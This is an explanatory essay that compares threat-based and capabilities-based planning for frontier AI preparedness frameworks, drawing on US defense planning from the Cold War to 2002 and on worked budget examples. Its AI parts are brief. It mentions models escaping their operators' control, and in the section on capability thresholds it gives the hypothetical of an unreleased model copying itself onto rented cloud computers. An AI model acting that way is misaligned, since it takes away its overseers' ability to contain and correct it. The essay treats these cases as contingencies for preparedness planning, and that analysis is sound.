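# Threat-based and capabilities-based planning for frontier AI preparedness frameworks

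## The two planning methods and the two meanings of "capability"

Preparedness frameworks for frontier AI are plans that AI developers and governments write for severe harm from the most advanced AI models. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The harms include large cyberattacks, biological attacks carried out with a model's help, and models that escape their operators' control. Planners must decide what to prepare with limited money and staff, and they have little experience of such events at full scale to guide them.

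Military and civil emergency planners have worked on this kind of problem for decades and have two methods for it. In threat-based planning, the planner names specific threats or scenarios and builds what each one requires. In capabilities-based planning, the planner looks for capacities that help across a wide range of possible threats and chooses among them within a budget. The US defense establishment has argued over the two since the end of the Cold War, partly because the word "capability" can refer to the attacker or to the defender. The confusion is worse in AI policy because the word usually refers there to something an AI model can do.

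### What each method produces

A threat-based plan lists threats and a counter to each. A town that plans this way might list floods, wildfires and chemical spills, then pay for a levee, a firebreak and a hazmat team. In *Defense Governance and Management*, a guide to force planning for foreign defense ministries, Taliaferro, Gonzalez and colleagues (2019) consider the method useful when planners can easily recognize the threats and describe them in one or a few scenarios. They also state the usually unwritten assumption that a force able to beat the few threats on the list will be good enough for any lesser threat that arises instead. A short list is enough if that assumption holds, but if it fails, the town could face an earthquake, for example, with defenses that don't help against it.

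The usual definition of capabilities-based planning comes from *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a 2002 monograph that Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, wrote for the Pentagon. Davis identified three features. First, the planner treats uncertainty as part of the problem from the start. Second, the planner builds general potential to handle many challenges and circumstances, whereas the older style solved one well-defined problem. Third, the planner works within a budget and so cannot prepare for every possibility.

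The product is a list of functions with a level for each. Civil emergency planners have their own version, all-hazards planning, which builds common functions for every kind of disaster. *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's guide for states and towns, illustrates it with floods, wildfires and releases of hazardous material. These hazards differ in how fast they arrive and how much ground they cover, but any of them may force a town to order an evacuation and open shelters, and the general tasks are the same each time. The town therefore covers evacuation and shelter once, in its base plan, and uses annexes for whatever is specific to one hazard.

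The level of performance matters as much as the function. Taliaferro and colleagues compared the definitions of "capability" used by five countries' defense establishments and found that all of them include the means to do a task, a standard of performance, and the conditions under which the standard must hold. "Evacuate the town" names only the task, whereas "move 20,000 people out within twelve hours, at night, with one bridge closed" describes a capability that the town can test whether it has. An AI developer's equivalent might be to shut down every running copy of a model within an hour, including copies on another company's computers.

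FEMA says planners commonly combine capabilities-based, function-based and scenario-based planning, and that some see the capabilities-based kind as a blend of the other two because it goes from scenario to task to capability. Davis went further and called the contrast between capabilities-based and threat-based planning a red herring. He argued that capabilities-based planners worry about threats too, and that nobody seriously proposes to spend nearly $400 billion a year on insurance against an abstract possibility. In his view, the real opposite of capabilities-based planning is dependence on one or a very few "point scenarios", each with a particular enemy, a particular war and particular assumptions about it. The National Research Council's *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) likewise faulted the older analysis more for its point scenarios than for its use of threats. In 2017 *Bad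 Idea*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the debate largely false because both methods assess threats and differ only in the range they examine.

This is right about a plan's inputs but neglects its outputs. A planner can lengthen the list from three threats to fifty and still develop a separate countermeasure for each. Another planner can study a single flood and produce an evacuation plan that also works for wildfires. The width of the scenario space (the full range of circumstances against which planners test a plan) is a separate choice from whether to develop countermeasures for particular threats or functions that serve against many. An AI framework can consider a wide range of scenarios and still prepare only threat-specific countermeasures.

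### Who might cause harm, what the threat can do, what the defender can do

A plan can start from any of three questions: who might cause harm, what the threat can do, and what the defender can do. For an attack on a power grid, the answers might be a particular foreign intelligence service, the ability to take over the grid's control software, and the ability to run the grid by hand while engineers restore that software. A planner who starts from the first question gathers intelligence on the suspect, one who starts from the second studies attack methods, and one who starts from the third arranges drills and spare parts.

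The Pentagon conflated the three when it adopted capabilities-based planning. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), a periodic statement of US defense strategy, announced a shift from a "threat-based" model to a "capabilities-based" one that would focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who the adversary might be or where. The strategy chapter argued that the United States could not know which nation or group would threaten it decades later but could anticipate the capabilities an adversary might use. Two sentences later, without noting the change, the chapter used "capabilities" to mean those that US forces would need.

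Critics attacked the move away from named enemies. *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015), an essay in the US Naval Institute's USNI News, charged that the Pentagon had given up the rigor needed to identify adversaries and countermeasures in advance, and had thereby narrowed its strategic view. The charge has some merit, because motive helps determine which abilities an adversary will use, and a planner who stops asking who the adversary is learns little about motive. But it is hard to apply to Davis, who began with a list that included an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and used it to broaden the planners' imagination. Even CSIS, which defends his method, thought the 2001 review had described it extraordinarily badly.

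Taliaferro and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on British military planning, hold that the concept of capability is meaningful only when the planner specifies whose capability it is, to do what, and under what circumstances. In planning for AI, a model capability is something an AI model can do, such as find and exploit software flaws, and it belongs to the threat side of the plan. A response capability is something the defender can do, such as detect an incident, shut down a system or restore a service.

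### What an AI capability threshold measures

A typical AI framework runs from a threat model to a capability threshold, then to a test and a safeguard. The threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and how large the harm would be. For example, a criminal group with little expertise might use a model to break into hospital networks. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of model capability that triggers stronger protection. Here the threshold might be the ability to break into such networks without expert help. Evaluators then give each new model hacking tasks to see whether it has reached that level. If it has, the developer applies the safeguards it promised, which are measures that lower the chance or size of the harm, such as filtering requests, monitoring users or isolating the model. This promise is an if-then commitment.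 *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) credits such commitments with settling who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when they will need to act.

A capability threshold therefore measures what the threat can do. A framework that rests on such thresholds is not capabilities-based in the sense that Davis or FEMA gives the term. It lists named threats and attaches a counter to each, which is the threat-based method. The if-then form removes the need to predict *when* a danger will arrive, but somebody must still predict *which* danger, because evaluators can only set tripwires for dangers that somebody has thought of. Some safeguards help against many threats. Monitoring, for example, may catch a misuse that no threat model describes. A framework can thus contain response capabilities even though its writers did not choose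 them for their breadth.

Mengesha and colleagues instead define a government's capability as a function paired with a target, so containing a deployed model would be one capability and containing computing power another. One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. They argue that imagining this happening today is enough to work out who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers could stop it, without first estimating its probability. This seems a sound way to identify functions. But deciding how much of each function to buy, or whether the money would do more good spent on a specialist defense against the most likely threat, still requires estimates of probability.

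### A worked budget example

Those probabilities may not exist in usable form. An insurer with a century of fire records faces ordinary risk because it can estimate the odds from those records. Planners face deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the odds or even on the list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* divides the disagreement into three parts: how the system works, what probabilities to put on its key variables, and how to value the results. AI involves deep uncertainty at least about the probabilities, since experts' timelines for it differ by orders of magnitude, as Mengesha and colleagues note.

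In an invented example, a planner has two units of budget, and one harmful event will occur. The planner has a list of three threats, A, B and C. The chance that the event is not on the list is *q*. If it is on the list, the chances that it is A, B or C are 60, 30 and 10 percent respectively. Any event, listed or not, does 100 units of harm without any defense. One unit of budget buys a specialist defense, which stops one listed threat completely and does nothing against any other event. The planner can also buy general capacity, which cuts the harm from any event by 30 percent for one unit and by 50 percent for two.

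Suppose the planner buys specialists against A and B. If the event is on the list, only C causes a loss, and the average loss is 10. If it is off the list, the loss is the full 100. The expected loss is 10(1 − *q*) + 100*q*, or 10 + 90*q*. With two units of general capacity, the loss is 50 whatever happens. With one unit on A and one on general capacity, B and C can still cause harm. Their combined chance is 40 percent and the harm is reduced to 70, so the average loss from a listed event is 28. An unlisted event costs 70. The expected loss is 28(1 − *q*) + 70*q*, or 28 + 42*q*.

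| Purchase | Expected loss | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.45 | *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists against A and B | 10 + 90*q* | 10 | 28 | 50.5 | 73 |
| Specialist against A, one unit of general capacity | 28 + 42*q* | 28 | 36.4 | 46.9 | 57.4 |
| Two units of general capacity | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Specialists do best when *q* is below 0.375, the mix does best from there to about 0.52, and general capacity alone does best above that.

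The dispute between the methods therefore depends on both the chance *q* that the event is off the list and the share of harm that general capacity removes for a given budget. Suppose general capacity cuts harm by only 20 percent for one unit and 35 percent for two. Specialists alone are then the best purchase up to a *q* of about 0.52, and general capacity alone is best only above roughly 0.69. At *q* = 0.45, the best purchase changes from the mix to the specialists, although nobody has learned anything new about the threats. Two people can both favor specialists, one because the list looks complete and the other because general capacity looks weak, and different evidence would change their minds.

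It is easy to set *q* too low, because an event can match a listed threat by name and still arrive in a form that defeats the specialist defense. In this example, such an event counts as off the list. Davis warned that the name of a scenario gives no detail about the circumstances of the conflict, which matter enormously. However, the example also leaves out threat-based planners' usual assumption that a defense against the big threats will help with others. If the specialist against A also reduced the harm from some unlisted events, specialists would be the better choice over a wider range of *q*.

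A planner who cannot estimate *q* can still compare how much worse each purchase could turn out than the best available choice. The gap reaches 50 units for the two specialists (when *q* is 1) and 40 for general capacity alone (when *q* is 0), but never exceeds 20 for the mix. This kind of reasoning is behind the National Research Council's preference for portfolios that hedge across many possible futures.

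The example leaves out irreversible harm. It treats all losses as units that a planner can average and cut by a percentage, but some of the outcomes that worry AI planners can't be treated this way. General capacity provides much of its benefit after an event has begun, through containment and recovery, and a 30 percent cut may make no difference if no one can recover. A specialist defense that prevents one such event outright could then be worth far more than the event's probability suggests, provided that planners have included the event in their list of threats.

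## Planning for named wars, from the Cold War to 2000

For nearly four decades the Pentagon sized its forces on the assumption that preparing for the largest threat would also prepare them for smaller ones. Davis calls this the bounding-threat method and dates it from Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961. Planners kept using the method for about a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed by planning for wars with Iraq and North Korea instead. US forces spent that decade on operations that were smaller than the planned wars and often quite unlike them, which severely tested the assumption.

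### The bounding-threat method

Planners began with the most demanding enemy they could identify. They wrote one or two detailed scenarios for a war against it, fixing the warning time, the day US units would start to deploy, the day the fighting would begin and the forces on each side. They used these scenarios to work out what the United States would need to win, and the military services sought money for these "requirements". Any other task was a "lesser included case". Flournoy (2001) explains in *QDR 2001*, a National Defense University volume she edited, that planners accepted that the military might have to do such tasks but provided no additional forces for them.

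Davis describes the method as a trick, a shortcut that served reasonably well for many years. It worked because the Soviet Union challenged the United States worldwide, on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so a force that could meet it needed nearly every kind of capability. Davis also thinks US planners understood Soviet war plans fairly well, which made relying on a fixed scenario less risky. The secretaries of defense hardly expected the next war to follow that scenario.

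The assumption about lesser cases also faced fewer tests during the Cold War than it did later. In *American Strategy*, a study for the US Army War College, Metz (2000) lists limited use of active-duty forces outside war among the guiding ideas of Cold War strategy.

### From the Base Force to the Bottom-Up Review

When the Soviet threat began to shrink, Congress wanted savings. General Colin Powell, who held the country's highest military post as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried to limit the cuts. Cohen (2018) recounts in *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* how Powell's staff designed a "Base Force" with 10 percent less money, 20 percent fewer people and 25 percent less force structure than in 1990. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was skeptical but had agreed by June 1990. Powell based the plan less on a named enemy than on what he thought a superpower must be able to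 do, such as keep forces overseas and respond to regional crises. In 1990 he suggested planning for two generic wars, one in the "East" and one in the "West".

Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, thought the Base Force was too large and had the wrong mix of forces. He wanted to build a new military from the bottom up, based on the dangers the country now faced, rather than cut the Cold War military by a percentage. He became Secretary of Defense in 1993, and his Bottom-Up Review, completed that October, identified four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, aggression by regional powers, the failure of democratic reform in the former Soviet bloc and elsewhere, and economic weakness at home. The review sized the force mainly against large-scale regional aggression.

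Aspin rejected Powell's generic wars as too abstract and used two specific ones, a North Korean invasion of the South and an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. His staff estimated the forces needed to win one war, to win one while holding off the enemy in the other, to win both at nearly the same time, and to win both while also running a smaller operation. Aspin chose a force that could win both at nearly the same time, so that a war in one region would not leave allies in another exposed. The model for each was the 1991 war against Iraq. US forces would halt the invasion, build up strength, defeat the enemy and then provide for stability.

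Metz gives the package of forces that planners assigned to one war. Doubling it comes close to reproducing the force that Aspin adopted.

| Force | Base Force | Package for one war | Two packages | Bottom-Up Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Army divisions | 12 | 4–5 | 8–10 | 10 |
| Air Force fighter wings, active and reserve | 26 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Aircraft carriers | 12 | 4–5 | 8–10 | 12, including one for reserve and training |

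At the upper end of the estimates, two wars would take every active Army division and every fighter wing, and peacekeepers would have to come from the same units. The force packages for two wars required 200 bombers, but the plan provided at most 184. Up to 114 of those also belonged to the nuclear force. Planners expected to move some aircraft from the first war to the second. According to a RAND team that Cohen cites, even the larger Base Force could have fought two wars only with great difficulty. Powell had told Congress the same in February 1992.

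People at the time disagreed about what to call this kind of planning. Metz wrote in 2000 that the Pentagon had moved from threat-based to capabilities-based methods in the early 1990s. A senior defense official interviewed in *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says* (Garamone, 2001) called it "scenario-based, threat-based planning". The official's description fits better because planners soon treated the two wars as the new bounding threat, though Aspin's staff had presented them as illustrations. Davis adds that planners assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean forces than seemed likely to exist.

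### A benchmark that Congress could check

The two-war standard gave defense spending a clear goal, and outsiders could test whether the spending had achieved it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, did so within fifteen months. GAO's *Bottom-Up Review* (1995) examined the plan's assumptions one by one and found that the Pentagon had not fully analyzed several of them. The Army lacked enough support units of some types for even one of the wars. National Guard combat brigades were supposed to deploy within 90 days of a call-up but were having trouble completing their peacetime training. New transport aircraft might not arrive on schedule. Officers at two of the commands that would fight the wars expected a different interval between them than the plan assumed and wanted to deploy forces differently.

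Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to re-examine the review and report back by May 1995. The Pentagon later ran a war game called Nimble Dancer to see whether US forces could win both wars, and GAO's *Bottom-Up Review* (1996) examined the game's methods and results. When a plan names two wars, an auditor can check whether enough ships and aircraft exist to reach Korea and the Persian Gulf in time, but it seems hard to do this kind of audit on a plan that promises only "flexibility".

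The two-war standard also let legislators see that deeper budget cuts would put the ability to fight a second war in doubt. The Pentagon estimated that Aspin's program would save $91 billion over five years, short of the president's target of $104 billion. The threat was also real, since Iraq, one of the two assumed enemies, threatened Kuwait again in October 1994. Davis criticizes the method but concedes that serious planning needs specific scenarios and that people think more creatively about a war that could really happen. The official in Garamone's account wanted to move beyond the standard but granted that it had been useful when the Pentagon adopted it.

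A clear benchmark did not guarantee funding. When GAO reviewed the first multiyear budget plan based on the Bottom-Up Review, it found optimistic cost estimates and more programs than the proposed budgets could support. By the end of the decade, according to Flournoy, estimates of the gap between strategy and resources ranged from $30 billion to $50 billion a year. Cohen argues that, at least in the short run, budget cuts drove the decisions in defense reviews more than events abroad did.

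This makes the method harder to judge. The Army's shortage of support units for a single war, for instance, came from a failure to buy what the scenario required. A planner who started from general capacities could also have run out of money.

### Whether the largest war covered the smaller ones

The Pentagon reported about 50 major overseas operations between the Gulf War and March 1999, each involving at least 500 personnel. John Spinelli, an Army officer who analyzed the list for Flournoy's volume, counted eleven peacekeeping or peace enforcement missions, nine evacuations of civilians and nine humanitarian operations, along with naval blockades, air patrols and other tasks. None was a war like those in the two scenarios, although at least seven took place in Iraq or Kuwait. The list leaves out the 1999 air war over Kosovo and disaster relief inside the United States.

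These operations cost more than $21 billion from 1991 through 1999, not counting Yugoslavia and the most recent air operations over Iraq. The sum was small for the Pentagon, but it hurt readiness because the services generally did not budget for such operations in advance, so commanders took money from training and maintenance. Congress might repay it later, but by then the original programs had fallen behind.

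Somalia was the clearest case of a small operation that the force built for big wars was poorly suited to support. GAO's *Peace Operations* (1995) reports that the Army sent only about a brigade, roughly a third of a division, but this took every active-duty team that managed traffic through air terminals and 75 percent of the active petroleum supply companies. The Army also used up all the units it had set aside for emergencies in several other specialties, including water purification and cargo transfer. Armored divisions, the core of the planned wars, were under much less strain.

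Part of the reason was that the Army kept many support units in the reserves. The government for the most part did not activate those reserves for peace operations, and only a larger emergency would have led it to do so. The Army also kept support units 10 to 20 percent below their authorized strength in peacetime and filled them by borrowing people from units that were staying home.

The number of units the services needed depended on how long an operation lasted as well as on its size. Most units can go at once in a major war, but an operation that lasts for years needs replacements. Spinelli estimated that the services generally need four or five units for each one they keep deployed, to allow for training, repairs and rest. The Navy needed 12 carriers to keep three deployed forward at all times, more than the eight to ten it needed for two wars.

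A smaller operation is therefore a lesser case only if the war force has enough units of every type that the operation needs. Let *s* be the number of units of one type that must stay in the field, *r* the number needed to keep one there, and *w* the number available from the force built for war. The war force covers the operation only if *r* × *s* is no greater than *w* for every type. Suppose a war requires ten water purification units and a relief mission requires three in the field. If *r* is four, the mission needs twelve units, two more than the war force has, and extra tanks cannot replace them.

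To address this, the plan called for pulling forces out of small operations if a major war began. GAO doubted that they could leave quickly. A new war would first need the transport and port units, but those units also had to load the other departing forces. Specialized aircraft could fly out at once, but their spare parts and ground crews would have to wait for transport planes.

Small peace operations also made the force that was supposed to cover them less ready for war, because some crews missed training they would have had to make up before they fought. In the first half of 1994, 48 percent of the crews of the EF-111, a radar-jamming aircraft, and 42 percent of active-duty crews of the F-4G, another specialized aircraft, received waivers for training they had missed because of these operations.

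Some evidence supports the assumption. When Iraq threatened Kuwait in October 1994, US aircraft were already flying from Saudi Arabia, which greatly helped the first response. The Navy and Marine Corps, which normally operate far from home, coped better than the Army and Air Force. The military also carried out all of these operations. So the assumption held in the weak sense that a force built for two large wars could usually mount a smaller operation. But it failed as a basis for budgeting, because the smaller operations added costs of their own.

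The short list caused this failure more than the practice of naming threats did. Planners could have put a long peacekeeping mission on the list and sized some units for it. Flournoy and her co-author Kenneth McKenzie proposed something close to this in 2001. They wanted planners to count peacetime demands explicitly, so that treating any of them as a lesser case would be a conscious decision. Davis likewise argued that Iraq and North Korea mainly required forces already in place or able to arrive quickly, and that the required size of the total force depended more on the variety of US commitments around the world.

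The two scenarios also gave planners little reason to buy some capabilities. Davis lists several that core planning scenarios had never highlighted, including ground units that could find and destroy terrorist groups, defenses for US territory, and ways to manage the aftermath of an attack there. He was writing with hindsight, after September 11, 2001, but the Pentagon's 1997 defense review had already warned that enemies might avoid a direct fight and turn to terrorism, including against Americans at home. Metz notes that the same review still focused mostly on large cross-border invasions, on the model of the 1991 Gulf War.

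## The capabilities-based method as designed, 2001 to 2002

In the Quadrennial Defense Review of September 30, 2001, the Department of Defense stopped sizing US forces for two named wars, one in Northeast Asia and one in Southwest Asia. It had largely finished the review before the attacks of September 11. The department wanted planners to build a portfolio of capabilities that would hold up in many kinds of conflict, but it did not explain how to choose the portfolio. Davis published a method for doing so in April 2002. In 2005, the National Research Council noted that the government still had no official definition of capabilities-based planning, and it used Davis's definition.

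### What the 2001 review changed

The review told planners to focus on how an enemy might fight, which is still a fact about the threat. In *Rumsfeld Says*, a report for the Pentagon's news service (Kozaryn, 2002), Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld compared this approach to protecting a home from burglars. A homeowner cannot know who will try to break in, or when, but knows that a burglar might pick the lock, and so fits a good deadbolt.

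The deadbolt works against every burglar who picks locks, which is better than preparing for one particular burglar, but it doesn't stop someone who breaks a window. An alarm, a neighbor with a spare key, or money to replace stolen goods would help in either case. Rumsfeld's homeowner now asks what an attacker can do instead of who might attack, but has not yet asked what the household can do once someone is inside.

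The new standard for sizing the force required US forces to defend the United States, deter attacks in four critical regions, defeat aggressors in two overlapping conflicts, and carry out a limited number of smaller operations. In one of the two conflicts, the president could also order them to occupy the aggressor's country or replace its government. The department addressed the main failure of the 1990s by promising to count the units it needed for rotation on long deployments and to keep enough specialized units for small operations.

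The forces hardly changed at first. The Department of Defense started with the existing force, which included ten active Army divisions and twelve aircraft carriers, the same numbers Aspin had adopted in 1993. It judged that this force could carry out the new strategy at moderate risk, though some combinations of wars and smaller operations would carry high risk.

### From a long list to a few missions

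Davis began with threats, listing fifteen illustrative scenarios only to widen the planners' imagination. They range from a North Korean invasion of the South to an attack on drug lords in Latin America. Some name a country, while others are generic, such as intervening early in the "next Bosnia". The list covers only forces that the United States would send abroad.

Each entry on the list stands for a great many possible wars. To explore them, the planner varies six groups of assumptions:

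- the political setting, including who is allied with whom and how much warning there is
- each side's objectives and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
- how well those forces would actually fight
- terrain and weather
- whatever else a model of the war must assume, such as how fast armies move

Together these make up the scenario space. Whether US forces have an hour's warning or a week's may matter more than which country is invading. The criteria for success also matter, since stopping an army early is a different task from stopping it eventually.

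The planner then generalizes from the list to a few demanding missions. Davis proposed seven, among them halting an invasion quickly, destroying mobile missile launchers, stopping mass killing in a small conflict, and destroying terrorist strongholds. He left out whatever the military services would do without prompting, writing that it would be silly for the Secretary of Defense to spend time urging the Air Force to be able to control the skies. He also insisted that missions describe results a commander may have to achieve, such as "halt an invasion quickly," rather than things the Pentagon buys, such as "more communications bandwidth." Planners can then test whether the forces could achieve those results.

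There is no rule for choosing the missions, and Davis acknowledged that other analysts might draw up a somewhat different list. The quality of the plan depends heavily on this choice, because an unforeseen threat is covered only if it happens to require one of the selected missions. Such coverage is more likely than under a plan for two wars, but it isn't guaranteed.

Next, the planner breaks each mission into critical components, any of which would make the whole mission fail if it failed. The four components of halting an invasion are setting up command and intelligence, bringing in troops and supplies, getting past the enemy's air defenses, and attacking the advancing army. There may be several ways to achieve a component. For example, aircraft can get past air defenses by destroying them, using stealth, or firing from beyond their range. Davis compared the result to a success tree, the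 inverse of the fault trees that nuclear engineers use to trace how a reactor might fail. The requirement specifies what the component must achieve, and the services are free to choose how.

### Halting an army within 100 kilometers

The planner then tests possible forces across the scenario space. Davis illustrated this with an invading army that aircraft and missiles must stop without help from ground forces. His goal was to stop the army within 100 km, roughly the depth of Kuwait. An army that meets little opposition on the ground can advance 40 to 100 km a day, so the defenders may have only a day or two.

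Five variables determine how far the army gets:

- its average speed
- the number of armored vehicles that the defenders must destroy before it stops
- the delay before they can attack, because of enemy air defenses
- the number of vehicles that each "shooter" destroys per day after that
- the number of shooters in place on the first day of the war

A shooter is equivalent to one F-16 fighter, though the actual force could mix bombers, naval aircraft and missiles. Davis charted the results for two values of each variable: speeds of 35 and 70 km a day, 1,000 and 3,000 vehicles, delays of one and five days, four and eight kills per shooter per day, and 100 and 200 shooters.

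In the combination he describes as meeting the goal, the army moves at 35 km a day and stops after losing 1,000 vehicles, the delay is no more than a day, and at least 100 shooters achieve at least four kills per shooter per day. The 1,000-vehicle threshold depends on the army's morale as well as its size. It could be 20 percent of a five-division force with little will to fight, or half of a determined two-division force.

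A rough calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose 12 more shooters arrive each day, as in Davis's example, and each destroys vehicles at a steady rate once the delay is over. Let *N* be the number of shooters on the first day, *k* the kills per shooter per day, *d* the delay in days and *Z* the number of vehicles to destroy. The army stops on the day *t* when *k*[*N*(*t* − *d*) + 6(*t*² − *d*²)] reaches *Z*. The first term in the brackets is the number of shooter-days of attack by the original shooters, and the second is the number by later arrivals. The distance the army travels is *t* times its speed.

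| Speed (km/day) | Vehicles to destroy | Delay (days) | Kills per shooter per day | Shooters on day one | Distance (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 100 | 106 |
| 35 | 1,000 | 1 | 8 | 100 | 72 |
| 35 | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 200 | 75 |
| 35 | 3,000 | 1 | 4 | 100 | 218 |
| 35 | 3,000 | 1 | 8 | 200 | 94 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 1 | 8 | 200 | 111 |
| 35 | 1,000 | 5 | 8 | 200 | 192 |

The top row is Davis's minimum case, and the calculation is too crude to distinguish 100 km from 106 km. In the bottom row, even the slower army covers 175 km during the five-day delay before anyone fires at it, so no number of additional aircraft can meet the goal. An army moving at 70 km a day covers 70 km during a one-day delay, which leaves the defenders about ten hours to stop it. More aircraft and better weapons help a great deal, but only after other measures have slowed the army and shortened the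 delay.

A single scenario with fixed assumptions would hide this. If planners assume a slow army and a short delay, buying aircraft always looks worthwhile. Davis concluded that good options would need forces already in the region, a standing command staff, weapons that aircraft can fire from a distance, and small bombs that let each flight hit more targets.

This example built on earlier work at RAND. *Exploratory Analysis of "The Halt Problem"* used a simple spreadsheet model to run tens of thousands of cases. Davis, Bigelow and McEver (1999), in *Analytical Methods for Studies and Experiments on "Transforming the Force"*, concluded that an early halt in a place like Kuwait was very difficult but feasible in some circumstances, and that slowing the enemy was critical. They also wanted military experiments to measure what models could not, such as how quickly a new joint headquarters would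 become competent to direct long-range attacks.

The models had to be simple because a detailed one has too many variables to explore systematically. Davis wanted planners to check the simple models against detailed ones, war games and real-world evidence. His example shows why such checks are needed. In the successful case, the attacking army advances 35 km a day, which is below his own range for an army facing little opposition, so the defenders must somehow slow it down. He suggested bombing bridges and other choke points early. He thought no one could credibly calculate how much such attacks would slow an army, so he treated speed as an input, which means the model does not explain one of its most important variables.

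The example also covers many versions of only one kind of war, a narrower range than the phrase "scenario space" suggests. All its cases take place in the deserts of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, and Davis noted that the relevant variables would change somewhat for Korea. Covering other kinds of war would take more studies like it.

### Choosing within a budget

Planners can't afford every capability, even if they know which forces would succeed at each mission and where in the scenario space those forces would fail. Davis thought no rigorous method could settle how much of one capability to give up for another, because the answer depends on too many judgments. He proposed a scorecard to organize those judgments and illustrated it with made-up scores and costs.

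The scorecard rates each purchase from 0 to 10 in four categories. Performance in "Class A" conflicts has a weight of 1/3, performance in "Class B" conflicts 1/6, force management 1/4, and reassuring allies and deterring enemies 1/4. The existing force scores 5 in every category. A standing headquarters for joint operations scores 7, 7, 5 and 8, which gives a weighted total of 7/3 + 7/6 + 5/4 + 8/4, or 6.75. It costs $0.25 billion, so its ratio of score to cost is 27. Extra support units that let Army brigades operate independently score 6, 8, 8 and 7, for a weighted total of 7.08. They cost $0.30 billion, so their ratio is about 24.

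Davis divided the total score by the cost. Strictly, a purchase should get credit only for what it adds to the baseline of 5. The last column of the table makes that correction.

| Purchase | Cost ($ billion) | Weighted score | Score per $ billion | Gain over baseline per $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bombs | 0.05 | 6.17 | 123 | 23.3 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 0.25 | 6.75 | 27 | 7.00 |
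| Support for independent brigades | 0.30 | 7.08 | 24 | 6.94 |
| One more squadron of F-22 fighters | 0.60 | 6.17 | 10 | 1.94 |
| Command and surveillance package 1 | 1.00 | 6.42 | 6 | 1.42 |
| Command and surveillance package 2 | 2.00 | 7.00 | 4 | 1.00 |

The order is the same either way, but with other options it could differ. A useless purchase that cost $0.05 billion would keep the baseline score of 5, so its ratio of score to cost would be 100, ahead of the headquarters, even though its gain would be zero. Davis evidently meant gains, since he wrote that an option that achieves nothing except a saving has a ratio of zero.

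The headquarters and the brigade support are also nearly tied once the calculation uses gains. If the four categories had equal weights, the brigade support would move ahead, 7.5 to 7.0, though Davis's ratio would still favor the headquarters. The near tie matters less because Davis did not want anyone to apply the ranking mechanically. He recommended repeating the exercise from about three respectable points of view, such as that of an official worried about readiness today and that of another worried about a major war in twenty years. If a purchase ranks high in every version, even people who prefer something else will find it embarrassing not to fund it. He expected the small bombs and the headquarters to pass this test.

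The three items at the top of the table together cost $0.60 billion, the same as the extra F-22 squadron, so the budget makes it hard to avoid choosing between them. Someone who considers the squadron alone may well decide that the F-22 is a superb aircraft at a reasonable price. The squadron's rank also depends on what the force already has, as Davis pointed out. If the United States had no F-22s, the first squadrons might be worth far more than their high price.

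Brigade support shows that flexibility also costs money. Armies often save money by moving support units from brigades up to the division, but sending out one brigade can then take so much of the division's support that the other brigades are of little use. The Army had run into a similar problem in Somalia. Davis wanted forces made of modules that commanders could combine as needed, but he recognized that modules that can't operate alone don't provide this flexibility in practice. Commanders also need practice combining modules quickly, and he thought US forces lacked that practice for operations involving several services.

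Davis rejected deciding how much to buy by multiplying the probability of each war by its consequences. Some wars are unlikely because the United States is ready to fight them, so cutting forces because a war is improbable may make that war more likely. This is a good argument when the opponent watches the defender's preparations, but it doesn't apply to floods, which are just as likely whether or not a town has a levee.

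### Why Davis called the contrast a red herring

Davis objected to relying on one or two fixed scenarios, not to planning against threats. The method itself begins with a list of them. Planners in the 1990s believed that they had already guarded against the dangers of fixed scenarios, because Korea and the Persian Gulf are on opposite sides of Asia and would involve different styles of fighting, and the plans already exaggerated the enemy's strength. Davis answered that a scenario which is hard in one respect tends to be easy in another. A very large army takes time to prepare, and its preparations give warning. The standard scenarios also assumed that US forces could use well-stocked bases in the region. A smaller army could be harder to stop if it attacked with little warning and its leaders had frightened neighboring countries into closing those bases. In his view, the Pentagon's scenarios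 made very optimistic assumptions about some of the things that mattered most, despite its reputation for planning for the worst case.

Three years after Davis called the contrast between threats and capabilities a red herring, Ryan Henry, a senior Pentagon policy official, still used it to present the new method in *Defense Transformation and the 2005 Quadrennial Defense Review*: "rather than focus on specific threats, we focus on capabilities" (Henry, 2005).

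Davis also gave historical examples of the method, and he took part in the most instructive one. In the late 1970s, the National Security Council concluded that US planning had neglected the Persian Gulf. Davis was the lead author of the Pentagon study that followed in 1979. Over the next several years, the government bought fast transport ships, spare parts for transport aircraft, and ships that carried equipment for three Marine brigades. It also created a new headquarters, which became US Central Command. He and his coauthors stressed from the start that the Marine brigades could be used anywhere in the world. In 1991 the United States used these capabilities in its war against Iraq.

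A threat-based planner could also claim this success, because the scenario in the 1979 study was an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, planners turned to the defense of Iran and, according to Davis, overemphasized it for much of the following decade. The ships and the headquarters were still useful when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, which is some evidence that the capabilities did not depend on the scenario officials were studying. It is weaker evidence that they would be useful in other kinds of surprises, since both scenarios involved sending forces quickly to the same region.

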